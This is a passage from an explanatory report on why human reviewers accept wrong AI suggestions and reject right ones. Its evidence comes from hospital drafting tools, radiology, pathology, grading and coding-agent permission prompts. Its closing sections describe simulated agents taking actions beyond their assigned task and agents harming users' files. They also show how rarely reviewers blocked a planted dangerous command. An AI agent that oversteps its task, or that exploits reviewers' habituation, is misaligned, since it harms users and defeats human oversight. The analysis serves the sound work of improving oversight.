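A tool can also help its users even when its acceptance rate is low. Hu and colleagues describe a pilot in which staff used 20% of drafts on average and replied no faster than before, but reported significantly less mental workload and exhaustion. A team that judged the tool by its acceptance rate might have cancelled it.

The highest figure comes from a Dutch hospital, where 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks and started from the draft in 529 of them, or 58%. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, counted only messages that clinicians answered, and the clinicians had to choose between the draft and a blank page. Both conditions make a high rate more likely than in New York, so the gap between 19% and 58% is not evidence that the Dutch drafts were better.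 To comply with European medical device rules, the hospital had also instructed its model not to give medical advice, which probably made many drafts less helpful.

Starting from a draft is a weak form of acceptance. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared each draft with the message the clinician sent, using a standard score of word overlap. Only 227 of the 529 replies started from a draft matched it by at least 10%, which is 25% of all replies, including those written from scratch. Some of the other 302 clicks may have been mistakes by clinicians who meant to start from a blank page. But 25% may underestimate real use, because by another overlap score those 302 replies had a median similarity to the draft of 58%, compared with 16% for replies written from scratch. Clinicians saved no significant time overall even on replies that clearly kept the draft's text, with a median of 153 seconds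 against 157.

The choice between clicks and kept text also changes which departments seem to benefit.

| Department | Replies | Started from the draft | Matched the draft by at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopedics | 27 | 100% | 41% |
| Neurology | 77 | 95% | 60% |
| Gynecology | 108 | 69% | 19% |
| Nephrology | 68 | 44% | 29% |
| Oncology | 70 | 21% | 11% |

Gynecologists started from drafts much more often than nephrologists did, but kept the drafts' text less often. The amount of editing is therefore worth tracking alongside the acceptance rate. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations that judged drafts by how much of them a doctor would have to change. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the study's researchers, guesses that drafts help substantially only if they need less than 30% editing. The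 amount of editing still doesn't measure accuracy, because a hurried doctor may leave an error in place.

### Finding something broken

A drop in the acceptance rate is often the earliest sign that a release has badly broken a tool. Users of the hypothetical completion tool accept 36% of correct suggestions and 6% of wrong ones. If a faulty update cuts the tool's accuracy from 80% to 20%, the acceptance rate drops from 30% to 12%, which a team would notice within hours. This works only if reviewers reject most broken suggestions and the tool keeps showing them. A bug that hides half of all suggestions at random leaves the rate unchanged, so it makes sense to plot the number of suggestions shown as well.

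The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, has used override data to find faulty alerts. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of alert that interrupt staff and found that 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The worst of these reminded doctors to verify which medicines a new patient took at home, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. The reminder was reasonable, but a panel of experts found that it appeared at the wrong time, when doctors opened the list before pharmacists had finished their part.

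Other alerts had high override rates because regulations required the hospital to show them. Overrides of one alert, which warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection, rose sharply in April 2023 even though the software had not changed. The technical team found no errors in the alert's logic. The rise came at about the time the hospital ended universal masking for COVID-19. The team used override data to decide where to investigate, but had to interview staff to find out why overrides had risen.

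The override rate alone would not have singled out this alert. The three alerts with sharply rising numbers of overrides had an average override rate of 95.3%, compared with 95.0% for the eight that had been stable throughout. The rate separated both groups from the remaining alerts, which averaged 75%, but the change was visible only in the counts.

### Comparing two versions

The acceptance rate is much more useful for comparing versions when a team assigns users to them at random. Both groups then have similar people doing similar work over the same period, so any difference beyond chance comes from the version. If the team instead releases a new version to everyone and compares this month with last month, the users and their work may have changed too.

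The difference may still have little to do with accuracy, because a new version can also change h and f. De Moor and colleagues randomly assigned JetBrains users to have a display filter that hid completions they seemed likely to reject. Acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48% in relative terms, depending on the programming language, without any improvement in the underlying completion model. The share of code that came from the tool fell by 10% to 14%, but these declines were not statistically significant. A team comparing two models should therefore use the same display filter for both.

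The size of the suggestions should stay the same too. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a company could raise its acceptance rate by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other. Suppose users accept 30 of 100 suggestions. If the tool splits them and shows the second half only to users who accepted the first, users see 130 suggestions and accept 60. The rate rises from 30% to 46%, even though users accepted the same code.

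Analysts also need to use the user, not the suggestion, as the unit of comparison. The heaviest Copilot user in the 2022 study saw 15,832 suggestions in four weeks, about twelve times the median, and a few such people can produce a difference between groups. De Moor and colleagues avoided this by calculating statistical significance across users.

### Finding users whom the system serves badly

The overall acceptance rate can rise while the tool gets worse for a minority of users. Suppose that 90% of suggestions go to users of popular programming languages and 10% to everyone else, and that both groups accept 30%. An update raises the first group's rate to 32% and lowers the second group's to 20%. The overall rate rises to 30.8%, so the update looks like a success. Ziegler and colleagues recommend splitting the rate by programming language, natural language, editor and location, and holding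 back changes that make any of these groups worse off.

There is some evidence that the rate tracks perceived productivity more closely for groups than for individuals. In the Copilot study, differences in acceptance rate accounted for 38% of the variation in average perceived productivity between programming languages, compared with about 6% of the variation between individual users. The 38% figure is based on only a small number of languages. Averaging over many people removes much of the noise from personal habits.

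A low rate in one group is a reason to look at its suggestions, though the cause may be harmless. The oncologists in the Dutch hospital started from only 21% of drafts, and every department's drafts came from the same generic prompts. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspect that the prompts suited some specialties better than others, and suggest writing separate prompts for each. If they are right, the low rate pointed to a problem the hospital can fix. The professors in the ear study also had the lowest rate of their three groups, but all three groups received the same predictions, and the professors needed them less.

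## Why do reviewers accept wrong suggestions and reject right ones?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong. It raises the wrong-acceptance rate, f, while distrust of automated advice lowers the right-acceptance rate, h. These tendencies push the acceptance rate in opposite directions, but both reduce discrimination.

Psychologists call following wrong advice an error of commission, and missing a problem because the system did not flag it an error of omission. In breast screening, a radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because of a false alert makes an error of commission. One who trusts the software to catch anything serious, reads less carefully, and overlooks a cancer that the software also missed makes an error of omission. Errors of omission don't affect the acceptance rate, because there is no suggestion to accept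 or reject. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

### How a suggestion changes judgment

A suggestion can replace the reviewer's own search for evidence, because checking takes effort and a plausible answer makes that effort seem unnecessary. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people tried less hard when the AI's prediction was confident.

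Small differences in the effort needed to reject a suggestion can also affect how often reviewers reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some workers could reject a figure with one click, while others also had to type in the right one. The second group rejected fewer of both the wrong and the correct figures. Their accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% in the first group), because they made fewer needless corrections. The extra typing therefore raised the acceptance rate, even though the suggestions were the same and the workers judged them about as well.

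A suggestion can also anchor a judgment, which means that the reviewer's answer is drawn towards it even when it is wrong. Researchers measure this pull with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40%, and settles on 29%. The pathologist moved 9 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 9/20, or 0.45. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. A log that records only acceptance or rejection can't show that the pathologist partly adopted the advice.

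The third proposed mechanism is trust built on past success. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people came to rely on a system that gave direct answers and then became worse at noticing even its obvious errors. A short run of successes may not be enough to cause this. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong and found no meaningful difference in how workers treated the next seven.

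Some accepted errors have little to do with bias, because the reviewer doesn't know enough to recognise them. Beck and colleagues' workers caught 82% of the figures with garbled digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke one of the reporting rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Telling workers to be more vigilant probably wouldn't have helped much with either problem.

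### Radiologists and false ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggested ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

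| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion is correct, giving the correct rating means agreeing with it, so h was about 80% in all three groups. f is less certain, because a radiologist could choose a rating that was neither suggested nor correct. It was at most 80% for the inexperienced radiologists and at most 55% for the very experienced. The inexperienced group may therefore have agreed with wrong suggestions as often as with correct ones.

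These figures probably shouldn't be applied to a hospital without adjustment. The tool was simulated, no patient's care depended on the answers, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. The very experienced group had only five members. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have rated the same images alone. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder to read, that would explain part of the drop, though probably not all 60 points.

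*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that does include an unaided comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false alarms. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. This is better evidence that false suggestions change inexperienced readers' judgments. It also suggests that experts can be unaffected by some false alarms, though 30 readings per group are too few to be confident of that.

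### Doctors and faulty drafts

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. The other two overlooked signs of a possible blood clot and, in a child, of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

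If at least 65% of doctors missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited, at least 20% edited the draft and left the error in. A log that counts edited drafts as partly rejected would make these doctors look more careful than they were.

The share of faulty drafts that doctors sent unedited is hard to interpret without the same figure for the 14 sound drafts. If doctors also sent about 40% of the sound drafts unedited, their decision to edit was unrelated to whether the draft was wrong. If they sent 80% of the sound drafts unedited, they were much more likely to edit the faulty ones, even though they often failed to fix the error.

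Of the 20 doctors, 90% said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. But this was a simulation with fictitious patients, and doctors behave differently in live use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. The rate of 35% to 45% therefore probably overstates the rate in everyday practice. The finding that doctors can edit a draft and still miss a dangerous omission is more likely to apply there.

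### Pathologists under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working model's own errors instead of planted ones. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated again with the model's prediction on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

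The researchers counted harmful changes using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a certain genetic test. An estimate was correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments (7%), an expert who had been right without help moved to the wrong side, where the model's estimate also was. In 29 others, the model's advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one.

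The 7% is a share of all assisted judgments, including those where the model was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start, so it is not a wrong-acceptance rate. An expert can abandon a correct answer for a wrong suggestion only when the expert was right at first and the model was wrong. If that was true of a quarter of the judgments, experts gave way in about 27% of that quarter. The 7% therefore isn't comparable with the much higher error figures from the mammography experiment, which measure something different. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review in which the same measure ranged from 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

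Some of the 38 changes may not have been due to the model. People give slightly different answers when they see an image twice, as in the ear study by Yi and colleagues, and near the threshold a shift from 26% to 24% is enough to count as a change. A group that made both estimates without the model's help would have shown how many such changes to expect.

The evidence for anchoring is stronger, because it uses all the estimates. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. The AI's prediction also influenced experts when it was worse than their own estimate, though less strongly. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight near one half would generally be rational for independent advice given in good faith, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards another person's advice. On average,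 the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI than without it.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The experts made 19 harmful changes in each condition, but their final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. That difference could easily be chance, given the few cases and the wide spread within each group. It does fit the more reliable finding that the experts' reliance on the model, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, which was statistically significant. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

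Experience reduced reliance on advice in this study too. But people who rely less on advice also make less use of good advice, as the professors did in the ear study.

### Teachers and harsh marks

People also anchor on advice from other people, so an experiment needs a human adviser for comparison to attribute the effect to automation. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made this comparison by showing teachers a piece of student work with an incorrect mark and randomly attributing the mark to a human or an AI grader.

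Silicon Canals describes a study in which 1,339 Greek teachers each saw one five-part exercise, with every part already ticked as correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of five out of ten. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct parts, so the fair mark was eight and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw one with only one correct part, so the fair mark was two and the suggestion was too generous. The teachers then gave their own mark.

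| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, human label | Average distance from the fair mark, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too generous (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they believed an AI had given them. With control variables, the estimated difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the human label. For generous marks, the difference between labels was not statistically significant.

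The label matters less than it seems from the headline figure. A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would be three points off. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark could see the ticks but were still 1.38 points off on average, so most of the error occurred without any mention of AI. Teachers may also have had their own reasons for moving away from the ticks, such as wanting to encourage a weak student.

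The teachers' opinions of AI did not predict this result. On average, they rated the AI grader as less able, fair and responsible than a human grader, and were unwilling to let AI grade students' work. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that this distrust had not made them more vigilant. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weaker, because the teachers rated the grader only after giving their own mark, and those who had mostly kept the harsh mark had a reason to rate the grader well.

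The experiment shows that stated distrust is a poor guide to whether people will override a system. But it used only one easy exercise per teacher, in a survey that took a median of seven minutes, so it can't show how teachers would treat an AI grader they used every week.

### Rejecting correct suggestions

Reviewers also reject advice they should take. One cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an automated decision or prefer a human one. Beck and colleagues cite 2015 research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans overall.

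Another cause is overconfidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people gave AI predictions too little weight in the fact-checking experiment, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own judgment. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to ignore good advice.

Professional radiologists make the same mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. The radiologists also wrongly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both come from the same image. If a shadow on the image misleads both the radiologist and the software, their agreement is much weaker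 evidence than it seems.

This result is consistent with the mammography experiment, because a reviewer can rely on a system too little on average and still be misled by its individual errors. A reviewer who gives a very good system a weight of 0.4, when 0.7 would be better, is relying on it too little, but that weight still moves their judgment in the wrong direction whenever the system errs.

Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Access to the model helped the doctors little, perhaps because they rejected good advice or asked the wrong questions.

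How often each error occurs depends on the task. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to correct a wrong answer with the AI's advice. They abandoned a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of the cases where they could have. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the share of correct answers that teams abandoned rose above 10%. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5% of the time.

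In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who had expressed negative attitudes to AI a week earlier missed fewer errors, made more needless corrections and were more accurate overall. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards these results were wrong, which favours sceptical reviewers, so the results don't show that organisations should choose such reviewers in general.

Suppose a sceptic accepts 70% of correct suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, while an enthusiast accepts 80% of correct suggestions and 55% of wrong ones. When four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic makes the right decision 64% of the time and the enthusiast 60%. When only one in twenty is wrong, the sceptic is right about 70% of the time and the enthusiast 78%. The sceptic is slightly better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones in both cases, but rejects so many correct suggestions that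 the enthusiast does better with the more accurate system.

### When following the system is reasonable

An unbiased reviewer can have a high wrong-acceptance rate. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions with 95% accuracy, a reviewer is right 80% of the time without help, and their errors are independent. They disagree when the system is right and the reviewer wrong (0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases) or the reverse (0.05 × 0.80 = 4%), so the system is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, or 83%. Unless something about a particular case points to an error, the reviewer should accept the suggestion. A reviewer who always accepts has a wrong-acceptance rate of 100% and doesn't distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, but is right 95% of the time instead of 80%.

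People often do worse than they would by accepting every suggestion. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the advice was right 75% of the time, but even the group with the fullest display correctly accepted or overrode it only 66.9% of the time.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* uses a stricter standard, defining appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this definition, someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying. The right standard depends on the reviewer's purpose. Compliance may be the best policy if the aim is to get the most correct answers overall, but if the reviewer is there to catch rare, dangerous errors, accepting everything adds no protection.

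The definition of automation bias also requires that evidence against the suggestion was available. The teachers could see it in the ticks on their screens, and the doctors could read the child's symptoms in the patient's message. The radiologists' case is less clear. They had the images, but ten correct suggestions in a row had just given them a fair reason to trust the tool.

The harm from accepted errors also depends on how often the system is wrong. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the later part of the mammography experiment, an f of 50% means that 15% of all decisions are accepted errors. If 2% are wrong, the same f gives 1%.

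*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of a more accurate tool. Pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help, and the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. The trial counted 12 cases in which a pathologist became less accurate by adopting the wrong prediction. That is 10% of the wrong predictions but only 0.2% of all assessments. Improvements in accuracy were more common than losses.

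Results from real screening programmes are reassuring as well. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the image-reading workload by 44%. Radiologists in that trial may still have followed some wrong suggestions, but the gain in detection outweighed any harm this caused. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

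### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

An explanation often just makes a suggestion more persuasive, although it could help reviewers by giving them something to check. The fullest display in the used-car experiment, which included explanations, raised acceptance but barely improved discrimination between right and wrong suggestions. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes experiments with 301 people in which longer explanations from a language model raised confidence in its answers without improving discrimination. In medicine, *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

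Citations can have the same effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but their response to the advice depended greatly on whether it came with a supporting citation.

| | Without a supporting citation | With a supporting citation |
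|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice when initially wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Gave in to wrong advice when initially right | 8% | 65% |
| Difference | 26 points | 12 points |

With citations, physicians adopted much more correct advice but also far more wrong advice, and the difference between the two adoption rates halved. Advice with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole change. A team that added citations to its system and saw acceptance jump could easily mistake the jump for an improvement in accuracy.

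Explanations seem to help when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided. Spatola, citing a Stanford analysis, makes this point and adds that reviewers also need a reason to look closely. A doctor with two minutes per message can't check a suggestion against a citation that takes ten minutes to read. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also describes research in which explanations improved people's decisions about when to delegate, because they showed people how their reasoning differed from the model's.

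Confidence scores are another common proposal. RSNA's account of the mammography experiment lists them among possible safeguards, along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Scores help reviewers focus on doubtful suggestions if they are well calibrated, meaning that suggestions with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. But people in the fact-checking experiment reduced their effort when the AI's confidence was high, so errors made with high confidence are likely to receive the least scrutiny. General training may not prevent this. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians who had been taught about AI were still misled by a model's errors.

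The evidence for asking reviewers to explain their own decisions is more promising. In Tao and colleagues' study, students were much better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones when they had to write a reason for each decision, whether they accepted or rejected the suggestion. If only rejections required a reason, accepting would take less effort, as it did for workers in Beck and colleagues' study who had to type in the correct figure when they rejected a suggestion.

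## How do volume and repetition change what reviewers accept?

Most of the experiments described so far gave each reviewer at most a hundred suggestions. A programmer working with an AI agent may answer that many permission prompts in a day. When programmers stop reading the prompts, the usual explanation is "fatigue", a word that covers at least four different problems. A remedy for one may do nothing for another.

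Tiredness is a general loss of capacity after long work, and rest relieves it. Loss of vigilance is a more specific decline, in which people watching for an occasional signal detect fewer of them as the watch goes on. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this decline as well documented. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in these experiments are fleeting, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen until the reviewer answers, so a brief lapse of attention matters less there, unless the reviewer answers during the lapse.

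Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps looking the same. A habituated reviewer clicks before reading, and a prompt that looks different may restore their attention even if they are still tired. The fourth problem is rarity, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are uncommon. This can happen even to someone who is well rested.

### Why people miss rare errors

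In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people are much more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays had one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. For someone reviewing AI suggestions, the target is a wrong suggestion, so the miss rate is the wrong-acceptance rate, f.

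*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in a hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. The table treats each image as if it had come with the suggestion "no cancer".

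| | Clinic (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (f) | 30% | 12% |
| Correct suggestions accepted (h) | 80% | 73% |
| Discrimination (h − f) | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Both acceptance rates were higher in the clinic, though the difference in h could be chance. The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic, but at least one of the six laboratory readers found each of these, and all six found seven of them. The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

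A particular kind of error can also be rare even when errors overall are common. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players caught 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often corrects an agent's file paths may therefore still overlook a rare command that deletes a database.

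Reviewers don't always miss rare targets more often. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

### What happens as the model improves

If rarity does raise f, each remaining error becomes harder to catch as a model gets better. At the rates from the first experiment, reviewers would miss 3.5 errors per 100 suggestions when half of the suggestions are wrong and 0.3 when 1% are. Errors become 50 times rarer, but missed errors become only about 12 times rarer. The better model is still much safer overall, but each of its errors is about four times as likely to get past the reviewer. A team that assumed reviewers would keep catching 93% of errors would therefore expect far fewer missed errors than it got.

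The same effect complicates the acceptance rate because f, which was constant in the main numerical example, now changes with accuracy. Suppose h is 0.98, f is 0.60, and accuracy falls from 99% to 90%. If f doesn't change, the acceptance rate falls from 97.6% to 94.2%. If reviewers notice that errors have become common and f drops to 0.30, the acceptance rate falls to 91.2%. The larger drop would make the rate a better alarm than it was in the main example, but only after reviewers had noticed the problem themselves.

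How easily a team can reduce f depends on why people miss rare errors. Fleck (2007) and a colleague found that many misses in their experiment were slips of the hand. People had got used to answering "no target" quickly, knew a moment later that they were wrong, and corrected themselves when they had the chance. Giving reviewers a few seconds to undo an approval would help with such errors. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that in other experiments, forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets, and showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at didn't help either.

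Wandering attention may explain much of the rest. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rarity effect. The evidence depends on self-reports, and the rare targets still appeared in 10% of searches, which is frequent compared with the errors of a good model. But it suggests that people miss rare targets partly because long runs of searches without one are boring and their attention lapses.

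Expectations also matter. Becker and colleagues mixed 50 extra displays, each with a known target, into 250 ordinary ones and told people where the target was after each extra display. People found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, with almost no additional false alarms. The benefit appeared to come from making targets seem more common, and it was mostly limited to targets that resembled the inserted ones.

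Adding reviewers does not always reduce missed errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) pooled several people's judgments of each image, which usually reduced errors. Pooling did not reduce misses when targets appeared in 10% of images, because in one of the paper's studies individuals already missed more than half of those targets. When each person misses more than half, a majority vote increases misses. For example, if three people each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority vote misses 65%.

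### Approvals in Claude Code

Permission prompts are repetitive, and few of them involve errors. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, and Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%. The rise could reflect a stronger habit of approving, a better agent or a different mix of prompts.

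The gap between prompts and plans is weak evidence of habituation for similar reasons. Reviewers naturally ask for changes at the planning stage, and rejecting a plan before the work starts wastes little work. Plans also give reviewers more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that abstract plans and previews of file edits carry the most information, while the typical prompt, which shows a raw command on one line, carries the least. Someone can read such a prompt carefully and still not know what the command will do.

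To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The block rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

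The sample is large enough that chance would move the overall figure by only about two points either way. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster, less careful clickers from the start. If the decline is real, habituation or tiredness could have caused it. So could rarity, since more prompts also mean more safe commands for every dangerous one. An experimenter could separate these causes by independently varying the look of the prompts, the timing of breaks and the share of dangerous commands.

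About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue during the session can explain only a small part of the failures. Some testers may have brought the habit from earlier work, and others may not have understood the command. They also had little to lose in a test environment with none of their own code. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check by default, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The study doesn't report a comparable rejection rate for safe commands, which is needed to calculate how well testers distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

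An independent experiment found better reviewing and casts doubt on the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 simulated actions by an agent, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or rejected every action. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so the agent still had to ask them about most of these actions.

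The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 in the group that decided on everything, yet about 60% of its overreaching actions went ahead, against about 40% in the other group. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, so careless rules don't explain most of the failures. Yan compared whole designs, so it isn't clear why people with fewer prompts approved more. The f of about 40% in the group that decided on everything is still less than half of the 86% in Anthropic's study. Errors were much more common in Yan's experiment, which fits the rarity account, but the people and tasks also differed, and some participants may have welcomed the extra actions.

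Programmers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Others stop answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. The 97% figure therefore leaves out many decisions that the most impatient users would have made.

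### Alerts that doctors dismiss

In hospitals, too many alerts seem to lower the acceptance rate. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors override a median of 87% of drug interaction warnings. It also cites Ancker and colleagues, who found that providers paid less attention to each alert when a visit produced more of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so doctors also dismiss the alerts that matter.

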